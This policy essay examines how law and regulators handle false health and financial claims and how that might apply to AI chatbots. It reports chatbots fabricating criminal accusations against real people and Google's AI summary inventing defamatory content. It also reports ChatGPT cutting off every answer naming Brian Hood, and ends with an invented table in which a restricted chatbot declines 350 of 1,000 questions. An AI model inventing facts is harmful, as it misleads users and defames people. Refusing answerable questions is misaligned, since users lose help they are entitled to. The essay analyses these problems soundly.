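Another way to avoid First Amendment limits would be to treat a chatbot that gives medical advice like a doctor. States license doctors and discipline them for bad advice, and few people consider this censorship. But the Supreme Court has refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. In 2018 it recognised two exceptions. States can require professionals to disclose uncontroversial facts about their services, and they can regulate professional conduct even if this incidentally affects speech.

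In March 2026 the Court ruled 8–1 for Kaley Chiles, a Colorado counsellor who challenged the state's ban on therapy intended to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Her therapy consisted only of talking to clients. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chiles v. Salazar (2026)*, Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion held that speech does not lose First Amendment protection because a state calls it therapy. The law discriminated between viewpoints because it allowed counsellors to support a young person's gender transition but forbade them to talk the person out of it. Gorsuch also warned against deferring to prevailing professional opinion, since psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as an illness.

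According to Law360's *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope*, Justice Jackson argued in dissent that medical regulation inevitably takes sides because its purpose is to ensure "competence, not debate", and that the ruling threatens states' power to regulate medical care at all.

*Chiles* makes a compulsory list of approved medical claims harder to defend. A list that includes "this vaccine is safe" and leaves out every contrary statement favours one view, even if the evidence supports that view. A rule that required the same evidence for favourable and unfavourable claims would stand a better chance. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote that the case would have been closer if the law had restricted content without favouring a viewpoint. Malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove that bad advice caused an injury, also look legally safer than rules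 about what an adviser may say.

### The different starting point in Britain and the EU

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression, but lets governments restrict it by law if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Permitted aims include protecting health and people's reputations. British courts apply the Convention through the Human Rights Act 1998. European judges generally give governments wide latitude to restrict commercial statements.

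EU limits on health claims can block a claim even if it is true. In *Deutsches Weintor* (2012), a German wine cooperative wanted to describe a low-acid wine as easily digestible. The EU's health claims regulation forbids health claims for drinks with more than 1.2% alcohol, and the Court of Justice upheld the ban against a challenge based on the freedom to run a business. The court reasoned that even if the wine was easy to digest, the label was incomplete because it left out the dangers of drinking alcohol. An American court following *Pearson* would probably have asked first whether a warning on the label could solve the problem.

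An approved list for chatbots would therefore have a better chance in Europe, especially where the chatbot promotes a product. If the list covered answers unrelated to a sale, the government would still have to show that a milder measure, such as labelling or an evidence rule, would not be enough.

### What defamation suits have achieved

Defamation law provides an early test of acting on harm afterwards, because chatbots have falsely accused real people of crimes. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly said that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in a Georgia court in 2025. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact, partly because ChatGPT had warned about its errors, and the journalist hadn't believed the statement. Walters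 also failed to show that OpenAI had been careless or that he had suffered any loss.

The result is hard to criticise on its facts, but it gives disclaimers a lot of weight. A company that warns everyone about errors may be better protected against lawsuits from people its chatbot defames, even though they never saw or agreed to the warning.

Other American plaintiffs have done better outside court. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in 2025 and took him on as an adviser. A settlement like this can satisfy the plaintiff, but it sets no precedent for later victims to rely on.

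A German court was tougher on Google, holding it responsible for a defamatory AI summary partly because the AI had made up information that appeared in none of the sources. Google had argued that its AI summaries, like ordinary search results, only present what other people have written (Prindle Institute, 2026).

Most false claims about drugs and investments don't defame anyone, so defamation law doesn't cover them. A patient who takes the wrong dose has to sue for negligence or a defective product and prove that the chatbot's answer caused the injury. If a buyer loses only £10 on a worthless treatment, a lawsuit isn't worth bringing, however many other people bought the same thing.

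The threat of a lawsuit can still change a system. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI over the false claim in ChatGPT's answers that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped expose the scheme. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it had to write his name. This blocked the false claim, but also any answer naming Hood as the whistleblower.

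## Does enforcement keep false claims down?

A lawsuit requires a victim who knows what went wrong and thinks it is worth suing over. Regulators such as the FDA, the FCA and the FTC can act without such a victim. Their published records are mostly counts of letters sent and promotions changed, which show how active a regulator has been but not how many misleading claims remain. Measuring that requires checking a sample of advertisements, and few researchers have done so.

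### The FDA's letters

When the FDA thinks a drug promotion breaks the rules, it usually sends the company an untitled letter asking it to stop. For more serious violations it sends a warning letter, which threatens further action. Neither letter imposes a fine.

| Period | Letters to drug manufacturers about promotion |
|---|---|
| Late 1990s | more than 100 in some years |
| 2010 | 52 |
| 2016 | 11 |
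| 2024 | about 5 |
| 1 January to 8 September 2025 | 5 |
| 9 September to 31 December 2025 | 69 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 10 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 10 |

The jump in September 2025 followed President Trump's order on drug advertising. King & Spalding's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) counts 64 untitled letters and 10 warning letters to manufacturers that year, 42 of them about television advertisements. The FDA also wrote to online shops, telehealth companies and pharmacies that mix their own versions of drugs, bringing the total above 200 letters, the most in nearly 25 years.

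Part of the increase in letters comes from the FDA splitting up its objections to a drug's promotion, which it used to put in one letter. In *FDA’s Crackdown on Rx Drug Promotion Ramps Up with Release of Letters*, Levy and Wicks (2025) looked at the first 40 untitled letters from 9 September, all signed within about 15 minutes, and found that they covered only 29 drugs. Under the old practice there would have been about 29 letters, so splitting the objections raised the count by more than a third.

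The pace has since fallen. The law firm Covington lists nine untitled letters and one warning letter from the FDA's main drug promotion office in the first quarter of 2026, and ten untitled letters and no warning letters in the second. At that rate, the office would send about 40 letters a year, far more than in 2024 but fewer than in the late 1990s.

Even the 2025 total of 74 letters is tiny next to the 100,000 or so promotional pieces that companies file with the FDA each year. That is about one letter for every 1,350 pieces, while five letters a year would be one for every 20,000. The comparison is rough because one letter can cover several pieces and some promotions never reach the agency. In two of the 2026 cases, the FDA complained that the company had not submitted the material. One involved the home page for Lucemyra, a drug for opioid withdrawal, and the other a podcast in which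 ImmunityBio's executive chairman said that its bladder cancer drug Anktiva "actually can treat all cancers".

ImmunityBio had already heard from the FDA twice about Anktiva, in September 2025 and January 2026, before the podcast and a television advertisement earned it a warning letter in March. Anktiva is not the only repeat case:

- ARS Pharmaceuticals received a letter about its allergy spray Neffy in September 2025, and another in January 2026 about similar claims.
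- BeOne received a letter in January 2026 about an advertisement for its leukaemia drug Brukinsa, in which a confused-looking man rides a gondola up a mountain. In May the FDA objected to a second advertisement, in which a worried woman crosses a narrow bridge and ends up smiling on a mountaintop. Both used the line "See your future clearly again".

The second Brukinsa advertisement shows a limit of acting on one advertisement at a time. A company can withdraw the one the FDA complained about and still have another with much the same message. The second advertisement may have been in production before the first letter arrived, so it doesn't prove that BeOne ignored the FDA.

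A letter also states only the FDA's allegations, which usually no court tests, so it doesn't establish that a claim was false. Many of the 2025 letters were about small text, or about dancing and quick scene changes while a narrator read out the risks. Levy and Wicks think the FDA may now object to advertisements that met its historical standards. If so, the number of letters could rise even if the advertisements didn't change.

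### Why the FCA's total doubled

The FCA got authorised firms to amend or withdraw 10,008 promotions in 2023 and 19,766 in 2024. A single firm withdrew 6,792 of the 2024 promotions, all in the third quarter. According to the news service FIN, many of these were old promotions withdrawn as a precaution. Without that firm, the 2024 total would be 12,974, an increase of about 30% instead of 98%. The 2023 total may include bulk withdrawals too, so even 30% is uncertain. The law firm Linklaters had suspected that the FCA was obtaining mass withdrawals from single large firms.

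The way the FCA counts adds to the problem. In the last quarter of 2024 it reviewed 1,358 promotions, and 78 firms changed 3,697, according to its *Financial promotions quarterly data 2024 Q4*. The number changed is higher because the FCA counts copies on different platforms separately and records the result when it closes a case, which may be in a later quarter than the review. A firm that posts the same faulty advertisement on its website and nine social media accounts could add ten to the total.

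The FCA links the longer-run increase to better detection. It says new technology helped it find substandard firms earlier and at scale, and compares almost 20,000 promotions changed in 2024 with under 600 in 2021. British financial marketing is unlikely to have become 30 times worse in three years.

A few smaller reviews come closer to measuring how often firms break the rules. In late 2024 the FCA examined 54 promotions for car finance claims from eight claims management companies, which help people seek compensation for a fee. Six of the eight had broken the rules, and 29 promotions had to be changed or withdrawn. The FCA had picked a sector it was already worried about, so that rate doesn't show how often banks or pension funds break the rules. Actuarial Post's *FCA cracks down on misleading car finance claims adverts* reports that another 170 car finance promotions were changed or removed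 in June 2026, bringing the total since January 2024 to 1,200.

The people who approve promotions have made mistakes too. In May 2026 the FCA published a review of ten firms that approve promotions for unauthorised businesses. Some had approved advertisements with unsubstantiated claims, and some had relied on third-party templates instead of checking properly (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA review of financial promotion approvers*, 2026). Two months later the FCA publicly censured Equity for Growth (Securities), a failed firm that had approved misleading promotions for mini-bonds (Professional Adviser, *FCA censures failed mini-bond firm over misleading promotions*, 2026).

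The FCA's *Previous financial promotions data* lists annual totals only up to 2024, so there is no comparable figure there for 2025.

### Sellers outside the system

Authorised firms can lose their licence, so they usually change a promotion when the FCA asks. Unauthorised sellers have much less reason to cooperate, and the FCA's main response is to issue a public warning. It issued 2,286 warnings in 2023, 2,240 in 2024 and 2,329 in 2025. Of the warnings in 2025, 1,528 concerned crypto, according to the FCA's *Information on crypto-related alerts* (2026).

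The best evidence on whether warnings stop sellers from advertising illegally comes from a week of coordinated action in April 2026. The FCA (2026) asked social media platforms to take down 120 accounts. It also found 1,267 illegal financial advertisements on Meta's platforms, which had reached at least 2.3 million UK accounts. Two-thirds came from firms or individuals already on the FCA's Warning List. The warnings may have protected people who checked the list, but they hadn't stopped these sellers from advertising. Meta and other large platforms require financial advertisers in the UK to be authorised or to have an authorised firm's approval, so their policies should have blocked the advertisements.

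Prosecution is slow and the fines can be small. Nelson (2026), in *Cost of FCA action over illegal finfluencer promotions hits almost £250,000*, reports on two operations against "finfluencers", social media personalities who promote financial products. One led to seven convictions in February 2026, with fines totalling £7,082, or about £1,000 each. A promoter who expects to earn more than that and thinks most people never get caught has little financial reason to stop, though a criminal record may worry them more than the fine.

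### The FTC's orders and the loss of refunds

The FTC usually settles its advertising cases. The company agrees to an order, typically lasting 20 years, that bars it from making the same kind of claim again without evidence. If it breaks the order, it can face a civil penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation. A first offence often carries no penalty, so a company may be able to run an unsupported campaign once and lose little beyond its legal fees.

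Refunds used to make that strategy riskier. For about four decades the FTC asked federal courts to make companies return customers' money, and it credited this power with $11.2 billion in refunds over five years. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the provision the FTC had relied on allowed only injunctions. The ruling overturned an order to pay about $1.27 billion in a case against Scott Tucker, whose payday lending companies had misled borrowers about the cost of their loans.

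The FTC can still get refunds by other routes. If a company has broken a specific FTC rule, the agency can go straight to court. Otherwise it generally has to win its own administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This takes years, and an honest but careless company may never have to pay. An AI company that published unsupported claims by mistake would often fall into that category.

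The FTC has tried to make first offences more expensive. In 2023 it sent notices to about 670 companies describing the kinds of unsupported claims it had already found unlawful. A company that receives a notice and then makes one of those claims can face civil penalties even if it has no previous order against it.

Legal orders don't stop everyone from making false claims. The FTC first sued the infomercial presenter Kevin Trudeau in 1998. A 2004 order banned him from infomercials for most products but let him advertise books, as long as he didn't misrepresent their contents. He then promoted a diet book by calling its method easy, when it involved severe calorie limits and daily hormone injections. A court ordered him to pay $37.6 million, and in 2014 he received a ten-year prison sentence for criminal contempt.

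Vague orders are also difficult to enforce. Under one order, Bayer had agreed to make claims for its supplements only with "competent and reliable scientific evidence". In 2014 the government accused it of breaking that promise in advertisements for a probiotic, because it had no clinical trial of the kind the government's expert wanted. The court ruled for Bayer in 2015, partly because the order did not explicitly require such a trial. A company ordered to have "adequate support" for its chatbot's answers could make the same argument.

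### What the counts leave out

The number of misleading advertisements a regulator gets withdrawn doesn't by itself show how common they are. If the number rises from 100 one year to 200 the next, companies may have published twice as many, or the regulator may have hired more staff or started objecting to things it once tolerated. A count of zero could mean that the rules worked perfectly or that the regulator had stopped looking.

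The FDA's record before September 2025 is hard to interpret. The decline from over 100 letters a year to about five could mean that companies had learned the rules. But FDA officials blame weak enforcement, and they found dozens of advertisements to object to as soon as they looked. Weak enforcement seems the more likely explanation, although the changing standards that Levy and Wicks describe make it less certain.

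To measure how well the rules work, researchers would need to sample advertisements without knowing which ones a regulator had objected to, check every claim in them, and compare the results with a baseline, such as the same market before the rules existed. Several studies have checked the claims in such a sample, but far fewer have included a comparison.

### Audits of drug advertisements

Wilkes, Doblin and Shapiro (1992), in *Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Leading Medical Journals*, sent each of 109 full-page drug advertisements to three expert reviewers, two doctors and a clinical pharmacist. The reviewers thought that 44% would lead to improper prescribing if a doctor had no other information about the drug, and they would have rejected 28% outright. These are high rates for advertisements aimed at professionals in a closely regulated industry. But most doctors have other information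 about a drug, so the 44% figure overstates the likely harm.

Korenstein and colleagues (2011) checked 83 medical journal advertisements against the FDA's list of ways an advertisement can mislead. Fifteen (18%) avoided every item on the list, 41 had at least one, and 27 didn't give enough information to judge. More than half of the 83 did not quantify serious risks. An advertisement could fail this audit over one poorly presented statistic, so more than 18% may have been honest.

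Faerber and Kreling (2014) studied television, where viewers have less chance to check claims. They took the most emphasised claim in each of 168 drug advertisements broadcast between 2008 and 2010 and compared it with the evidence. They rated 33% of these claims as true, 57% as potentially misleading and 10% as false. "Potentially misleading" was a broad category that included exaggeration, missing information and empty associations with a happy lifestyle.

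Half the ads in the study were for prescription drugs, where the FDA polices advertising, and half were for over-the-counter drugs, where the FTC does. The researchers rated 43% of the main claims for prescription drugs as true, against 23% for over-the-counter drugs. This fits the idea that stricter rules produce more accurate advertising. The difference could also reflect the products, because a company with a new prescription drug has large trials to cite, while a company selling yet another cold remedy may have nothing new to report.

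The three studies are fairly small, more than ten years old, and dependent on reviewers' judgement, but all three found that misleading drug advertisements were common under the FDA's rules. Outright falsehoods were much less common in the television study, roughly as one would expect if the rules discourage false statements more than misleading impressions.

### Did the substantiation programme make advertising more credible?

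In *Did the Federal Trade Commission's Advertising Substantiation Program Promote More Credible Advertising?* (1990), the economists Raymond Sauer and Keith Leffler tried to measure the overall effect of requiring evidence for advertising claims. They studied the early 1970s, when the FTC began demanding it.

Sauer and Leffler used market data to test indirectly whether the Federal Trade Commission's advertising substantiation programme made advertising more credible. They reasoned that advertising would become less worthwhile for companies if the programme only added paperwork, but more useful if it made people believe advertisements more, especially where buyers can't judge quality before they pay. They concluded that the evidence favoured greater credibility.

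This is encouraging for supporters of an evidence rule, and it is a better test than counting cases. But the study measured how markets responded and did not check whether individual claims were true. People might trust advertisements more because they have heard that the government monitors them, even if the advertisements are no better. The FTC also gained other powers in the same period, so it is hard to attribute any change to substantiation alone. And chatbot users may not need encouragement to trust what they read, since many already accept a chatbot's answers without checking.

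### Australia stops approving medicine advertisements

Australia offers a possible before-and-after comparison. Until mid-2020, advertisements for over-the-counter and complementary medicines needed approval before appearing on television, radio or billboards, or in print. The government then ended the requirement and relied on guidance, complaints and stronger penalties. Supporters of the change thought prior approval was slow and covered too little, because most online advertising had never needed it. Consumer advocates warned that misleading advertisements would reach the public before anyone checked them.

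If approval had been keeping false claims down, they should have become more common in the media that no longer required it. But comparing complaints in 2019 with complaints in 2021 wouldn't isolate the effect of ending approval, because several other things changed at about the same time. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, Australia's medicines regulator, had taken over complaints about advertising in 2018, and Parliament had strengthened its penalties. Then Covid-19 arrived a few months before approval ended, bringing a wave of claims about cures and immunity.

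A better study would use online advertisements as a control group, since approval never covered most of them. Researchers could draw random samples of television and online advertisements from before and after July 2020 and have reviewers rate the claims without knowing the date. If television advertisements got worse and online ones didn't, the loss of approval would be the likely cause. Nobody appears to have published such a study. Australia's government decided the extra check wasn't worth keeping, but the change doesn't settle whether approving claims first works better than punishing bad ones later.

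### Using AI to find violations

Regulators now use software to look for violations instead of waiting for complaints. In 2024 the FCA screened around 480,000 new websites that might have been offering financial services without permission. As a result, staff reviewed just over 3,700 websites and social media accounts, and the FCA issued more than 1,600 alerts. This is an efficient use of staff, since fewer than 1% of the sites led to a human review and over 40% of those reviews led to a warning. But the figures don't show how many of the roughly 476,000 unreviewed sites were illegal.

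AI has also sped up other work at the FCA. The FCA (2026) says automation has cut the time to handle simpler supervisory cases from up to four hours to about six minutes. The FCA's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* credits advanced analytical tools with helping to take down more than 190 scam websites. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority scanned about 28 million advertisements with its own AI system in 2024, and the FDA announced in September 2025 that it was using AI to monitor drug advertising.

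Sellers have AI too. In a survey the FCA (2026) published in November, a third of UK adults said they had seen an investment promotion in the past year that they believed used AI. Respondents can't always tell whether a promotion used AI, so the true share could be higher or lower.

### Policing answers by the billion

Chatbot answers are harder to police than websites, because there are far more of them and most are fine. Suppose a service gives a million answers about health and one in 1,000 contains a false claim. A regulator's AI checker catches 95% of the false answers and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It flags 950 false answers and 9,990 good ones, so fewer than one in eleven of its warnings are right. If a person needs six minutes to check each warning, the warnings from a million answers take about 1,100 hours to check, which is a day's work for 137 people, and those from a billion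 answers would take about 137,000 people a day.

The checker may also share the chatbot's mistakes. If both rely on similar models trained on similar text, the chatbot could repeat a false belief that is common online, and the checker could approve it. A regulator would need to test its checker on questions that experts had answered independently.

A regulator could estimate how often an AI service makes false claims by requiring the company to supply a random sample of its answers and having people check them. If 10,000 answers contained 10 false claims, the true rate would probably be between about 0.05% and 0.18%. At six minutes per answer, a team of 25 could finish the work in a week, and the same sample size would work whether the service had given ten million answers or ten billion. The process would have to protect users' privacy, since the sample would include questions about their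 illnesses and debts. Rare but dangerous errors would need separate testing.

A random sample of answers would let the regulator estimate how many false claims remain, which can't be worked out from the FDA's letters or the FCA's totals. The regulator could then base penalties on the estimated error rate. Because most false answers go unnoticed, such a penalty would be much harder to escape than a fine for each reported error. The regulator could take a new sample after each change to the model.

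## Do the rules also suppress true and useful claims?

True claims that companies leave out are hard to count, so researchers have mostly had to wait for a government to relax or tighten a rule, then compare what companies said before and after. Sampling a chatbot's answers would likewise not show a regulator how many true claims the chatbot leaves out.

### Fibre and cancer on the cereal box

In the 1970s, research began to link the insoluble fibre in foods such as bran to lower rates of colon cancer, and in 1979 the US Surgeon General recommended eating more fibre. American cereal makers could print the fibre content on the box but not the link to cancer, because the FDA would then have regulated the cereal as a drug. In October 1984, Kellogg broke this rule by advertising All-Bran with the National Cancer Institute's statements on fibre and cancer, with the institute's cooperation. The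 FDA chose not to prosecute, and other companies soon followed.

*Health Claims in Advertising and Labeling* (Ippolito and Mathios, 1989), a study by two FTC economists, compared the years before and after Kellogg's campaign. From 1978 to 1984, when people could learn about fibre only from government and general sources, the average fibre content of the cereal Americans bought did not rise. From 1985 to 1987 it rose by 7%, and the study estimates that advertising led about two million more households to eat high-fibre cereal. In FDA surveys that asked what people could eat or drink to help prevent cancer, 9% of respondents mentioned fibre, bran or whole grains in 1984 and 32% did in 1986. New cereals also contained more fibre. Those launched between 1985 and 1987 averaged 2.59 grams per ounce, compared with 1.56 grams for cereals on sale in 1984.

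The campaign seems to have reached people whom official advice had missed. Between spring 1985 and spring 1986, the share of women smokers eating cereals with more than 2 grams of fibre per ounce rose from 3.2% to 5.4%, while the share among non-smokers stayed at about 7%. Among nonwhite women, the share rose from under 1% to over 4%. The sodium in high-fibre cereals fell over the decade, although critics had worried that companies would advertise the fibre without mentioning the salt.

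The study has no comparison group, and President Reagan's colon cancer diagnosis in 1985 also drew attention to the disease. Even so, the journal version, *Information, Advertising and Health Choices* (Ippolito and Mathios, 1990), concludes that advertising was an important source of information. Ippolito and Mathios had warned in the earlier report that Kellogg's claims might not be typical, because few advertisers can cite an authority like the National Cancer Institute.

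The evidence that fibre prevents colon cancer also turned out to be mixed. Two large American trials published in 2000 found that eating more fibre did not stop precancerous polyps from coming back, although observational studies still link fibre to less colon cancer. It is still reasonable to say that fibre may reduce the risk, but an advertisement saying that bran prevents cancer would have gone too far.

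### Food advertising after the rules tightened

*Advertising Nutrition & Health* (Ippolito and Pappalardo, 2002) covers the claims in 11,647 food advertisements from eight American magazines between 1977 and 1997. In 1987 the FDA proposed allowing health claims on labels if they weren't deceptive, but it withdrew the proposal in February 1990. Congress passed a law on food claims later that year, and the detailed rules took effect in 1993 and 1994. The rules applied only to labels, but the FTC brought its advertising policy into line with them.

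The share of advertisements that mentioned a disease or a closely related condition, such as high blood pressure, peaked at 8.7% in 1989. It dropped steeply after 1990 but recovered to 6.3% by 1997. Some of the loss was therefore temporary and probably came from uncertainty while the FDA was writing the rules.

Comparisons between foods did not recover in the same way. The new rules required extra disclosures with claims such as "less saturated fat than butter", and comparative claims then fell for seven of the eight nutrients studied. The exception was total fat, which became the nutrient advertisers focused on most, even though saturated fat has a clearer link to heart disease.

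Advertisements for fruit, vegetables and juice fell from about 100 a year in the sample to about 50, even though supporters of the rules had hoped that reserving health claims for nutritious foods would encourage companies to advertise those foods more. Food advertising in magazines was shrinking anyway, but by less than half. The rules were also meant to stop companies from promoting junk food as healthy, but Ippolito and Pappalardo found almost no health claims for desserts, snacks or soft drinks even before the rules existed.

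They did not check whether each claim was true, so some of the lost claims may have been false. The US health secretary thought shoppers needed help, complaining that the grocery store had become "a Tower of Babel" (quoted in Ippolito, 1993). But vague terms such as "healthy" seemed to become more common when the rules restricted specific claims. To that extent, the rules replaced checkable claims with terms that hardly anyone could check.

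### Claims that Europe never decided

A company in the EU can be unable to make a claim only because nobody has ruled on it. The Commission halted the assessment of claims about plant substances because the human studies needed to support them were not available. The European Court of Auditors' *Food labelling in the EU* (2024) found 2,078 such claims still on hold, 14 years after the original deadline for a decision.

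Companies still make many of these claims, because transitional rules let them do so on their own responsibility. National checks vary. Belgium compares plant claims with an indicative list, while Italy and Lithuania have none. The auditors complained that shoppers see claims that no scientist has assessed for the EU, so the delay lets doubtful claims through as well as blocking potentially good ones.

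In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how the delay affected a newer product, a supplement containing saffron extract. Its German seller, Novel Nutriology, called the extract "mood-enhancing", and its website cited a study in which 77% of participants reported better emotional balance after two weeks. The Court's *Advertising using health claims relating to botanical substances is currently prohibited* (2025) explains that the ban applies until the Commission has examined and authorised a claim, unless the transitional rules cover it. For claims about mood, those rules required an application before 19 January 2008. The company applied for one of its claims in 2009 and never applied for the other.

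The 77% figure proves little by itself, since people often feel better on a placebo. But a company with an excellent new trial of saffron would be in the same position, while an older claim submitted on time can stay in use without assessment. In *Health Claims on Botanical Substances Prohibited Pending Commission Evaluation*, Parziale (2025) agrees with the court that scientific standards should be high but argues that the deadlock serves neither business nor public health well. He adds that a traditional herbal medicine can sometimes rely on evidence of long use, which doesn't count when the same plant is sold as food. The auditors wanted the Commission to deal with the backlog by 2027. In NutraIngredients' *European supplement regulations to watch in 2026* (2026), Patrick Coppens of the trade body Food Supplements Europe doubts that member states will ever agree on common rules.

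Claims about probiotics, live bacteria that are supposed to benefit health, did get decisions. *A Balancing Act* (Jost, Herzig and Birringer, 2025) counts 355 claims that EFSA assessed and one that it accepted, the claim that live yoghurt cultures help people who have difficulty digesting lactose. The Commission treats even "contains probiotics" as an unauthorised health claim, though Italy, Spain and France allow the word under certain conditions. According to the Food Safety Authority of Ireland's *Probiotic health claims*, a yoghurt label may say "contains live yoghurt cultures" but not just "live".

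Rosanna Pecere, who runs an industry association, complains in NutraIngredients' *Are the rules governing probiotics still built for a pre-microbiome era?* (2026) that companies can't tell consumers about strong science. But when probiotic producers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, they did not dispute that applicants had failed to prove specific benefits, according to the Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission deals with the labelling of foodstuff*. EFSA's objections included poorly described strains, weak studies and a lack of evidence in healthy people. Some strains may still work, but the refusals look more like a demand for better evidence than the suppression of established facts.

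Companies have got around the refusals. Jost and colleagues report that companies now sell many yoghurts by advertising the benefits of vitamins instead of the bacteria. The vitamin claim is authorised, but shoppers can't learn from it whether the yoghurt cultures do any good.

### Whether companies stopped doing the research

If a company can't advertise what a trial finds, it has less reason to pay for one. *Clinical research with probiotics as an indicator of global valorization* (Wiegers, van Beek and Larsen, 2023) covers 263 industry-funded probiotic trials in the EU. Trials of probiotic foods increased until about 2009, when EFSA began rejecting health-claim applications, and then levelled off and declined.

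The timing is consistent with the rules having slowed research, but trials of probiotic supplements roughly doubled between 2006 and 2022 under the same rules on claims. Growth in probiotic trials also stalled in North America, where the rules are looser. Khedkar, Carraresi and Bröring suggest in *Does the NHCR foster innovation in the EU food sector* that the regulation encouraged companies to collaborate on research. The regulation probably discouraged some trials, but nobody has shown that it reduced research overall.

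### Aspirin and the first heart attack

In January 1988, a trial of about 22,000 male American doctors reported early results in which regular aspirin cut the risk of a heart attack by 47%. The final report, in July 1989, put the reduction at 44%, from about 440 to 255 heart attacks per 100,000 men a year. Aspirin makers had agreed in 1988 not to advertise the early results. The Los Angeles Times' *Aspirin Makers Agree to Extend Ad Ban* (1989) reported that the FDA told the companies not to advertise the final results either, and that they agreed to continue the voluntary ban.

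Critics thought the silence cost lives. The economist Paul Rubin argued in *FDA's advertising regulations are costing lives*, from Emory University, that advertising would have been the most effective way to inform doctors and the public. Reason's *FDA Watch* added that no company would pay for FDA approval of a new use for a drug that anyone could make.

Bayer asked the FDA for approval, citing five trials with more than 55,000 participants in which aspirin reduced first heart attacks by 32%. The FDA refused in 2014, more than a decade later. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA denies upgrade in aspirin’s labeling* reports that the request covered only patients who had at least a 10% risk of heart disease over ten years or whose doctors had weighed the benefits and risks. The FDA said the data were insufficient and that it was waiting for trials then under way. Many doctors disagreed. According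 to NEJM's *FDA Comes Out Against Aspirin for Primary Prevention* (2014), the American Heart Association still supported aspirin for high-risk patients when a doctor recommended it.

Three large trials reported in 2018 found a much smaller benefit from aspirin than trials had in the 1980s. In the one that studied people with diabetes, 8.5% of those on aspirin had a serious vascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, against 9.6% on placebo. But 4.1% of those on aspirin had major bleeding, against 3.2% on placebo. For every 1,000 people, aspirin prevented about 11 vascular events and caused about 9 major bleeds. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force advised people aged 60 or over not to start taking aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. For people aged 40 to 59 at raised risk, it left the decision to patients and their doctors.

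The critics had treated the result of one impressive trial as settled. That trial did not find a clear reduction in deaths from cardiovascular disease, so it was weak support for the argument that the FDA's policy caused deaths. A campaign urging everyone in middle age to take aspirin would have persuaded many people who had little to gain, and the aspirin would have caused bleeding in some people.

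But the later trials don't prove that the original finding was false. The American Council on Science and Health's *Does An Aspirin a Day Keep the Doctor Away?* notes that doctors now treat high blood pressure and cholesterol, two major causes of heart disease, more aggressively. More Americans also smoked in 1988. Aspirin may well have helped high-risk men more then than it does now. An advertisement that described the trial's participants, gave the actual rates and mentioned bleeding would have been accurate in 1989 and would still be an accurate account of that trial today.

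A better example for critics is aspirin for patients who have already had a heart attack. Its benefit for them has held up, but according to Reason's *Ask Your Doctor*, companies could not tell doctors about it until 1985. The article also quotes an estimate by Charles Hennekens, who led the trial of male doctors, that between a fifth and a half of people who have cardiovascular disease or are having a heart attack don't take aspirin. Advertising might have helped, though many doctors had known about this use for years and still didn't prescribe it.

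### Information about unapproved uses

Doctors often find new uses for a drug after the FDA has approved it, and the Cato Institute's *Breaking FDA's Medical Information Monopoly* (1995) objects to limits on spreading what they learn. Tabarrok (2000) asks why the FDA requires proof that a drug works for its first use if doctors can then prescribe it for other uses without such proof.

Doctors learn about unapproved uses despite the limits on companies. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that unapproved uses made up 21% of prescriptions for 160 common drugs in the United States, and that 73% of this unapproved use had little or no scientific support. Eguale and colleagues followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec and found in 2016 that side effects were considerably more common when an unapproved use lacked strong evidence. When the evidence was strong, the rate was close to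 that for approved uses.

If companies could promote unapproved uses freely, many of their claims would be poorly supported. A rule that let them mention only the well-supported uses would suppress fewer true and useful claims than a complete ban, and the FDA's 2025 guidance is meant to allow this in communications to doctors. Patients mostly have to rely on their doctor or search for themselves, and no one has reliably measured how many have missed a good treatment as a result.

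Companies don't advertise some useful facts because they wouldn't profit from them. Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours tighter rules, notes that nobody advertises generic diuretics, which it calls the most cost-effective drugs for preventing heart attacks and strokes. Relaxing advertising rules would not change that. A chatbot could mention diuretics without needing to make money from them, so restricting it could suppress information that advertising never supplied.

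### Britain's advice gap

British financial firms say the rules make them withhold help. When the Treasury and the FCA reviewed the boundary between advice and guidance in 2023, firms said they avoided anything that might count as regulated advice because it brings extra duties and liability. For example, a pension provider might see that a customer is withdrawing money too fast but send only a general leaflet about making savings last.

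Firms have an interest in looser rules, so their complaint alone would be weak evidence. But the regulators created targeted support in response, which suggests they thought the problem was real. The rules still may not explain why so few people get advice, since advice is expensive and many people never look for it. Targeted support is also too new to show how many more customers firms will help now that they have more freedom.

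### Why some silence may be worth having

Defenders of claim rules reply that the rules are often meant to suppress claims. The European Ombudsman accepted that the Commission should err on the side of caution when a word might mislead shoppers into paying more for an unproven benefit.

False claims can also drive out true ones. Suppose ten supplements claim to improve sleep and only two work. A bottle that works is worth £20 to a buyer, but someone who can't tell the products apart will pay only about £4, because four out of five are useless. If the two good products cost £6 a bottle to make, their makers will lose money and eventually stop selling them. A rule that stops the other eight from making the claim lets buyers believe the two that remain. Sauer and Leffler found that the FTC's evidence rule seemed to make advertising more credible, which fits this argument.

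The benefit depends on letting sellers of the good products make their claims. If the rule blocks claims for all ten products, buyers are no better informed than before. A company with strong new evidence for a plant extract is in roughly this situation in the EU. The cereal case also shows that a true claim can spread without prior approval when a trusted body supports it.

### What would count as a chilling effect in an AI system

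A chatbot that declines to recommend an untested cancer cure is doing what the rules intend. To find out what else a restriction removes, testers could put the same questions to a model with and without it, and have experts judge the answers. The results for 1,000 questions might look like this invented example:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the restriction | 900 | 100 | 0 |
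| With the restriction | 640 | 10 | 350 |

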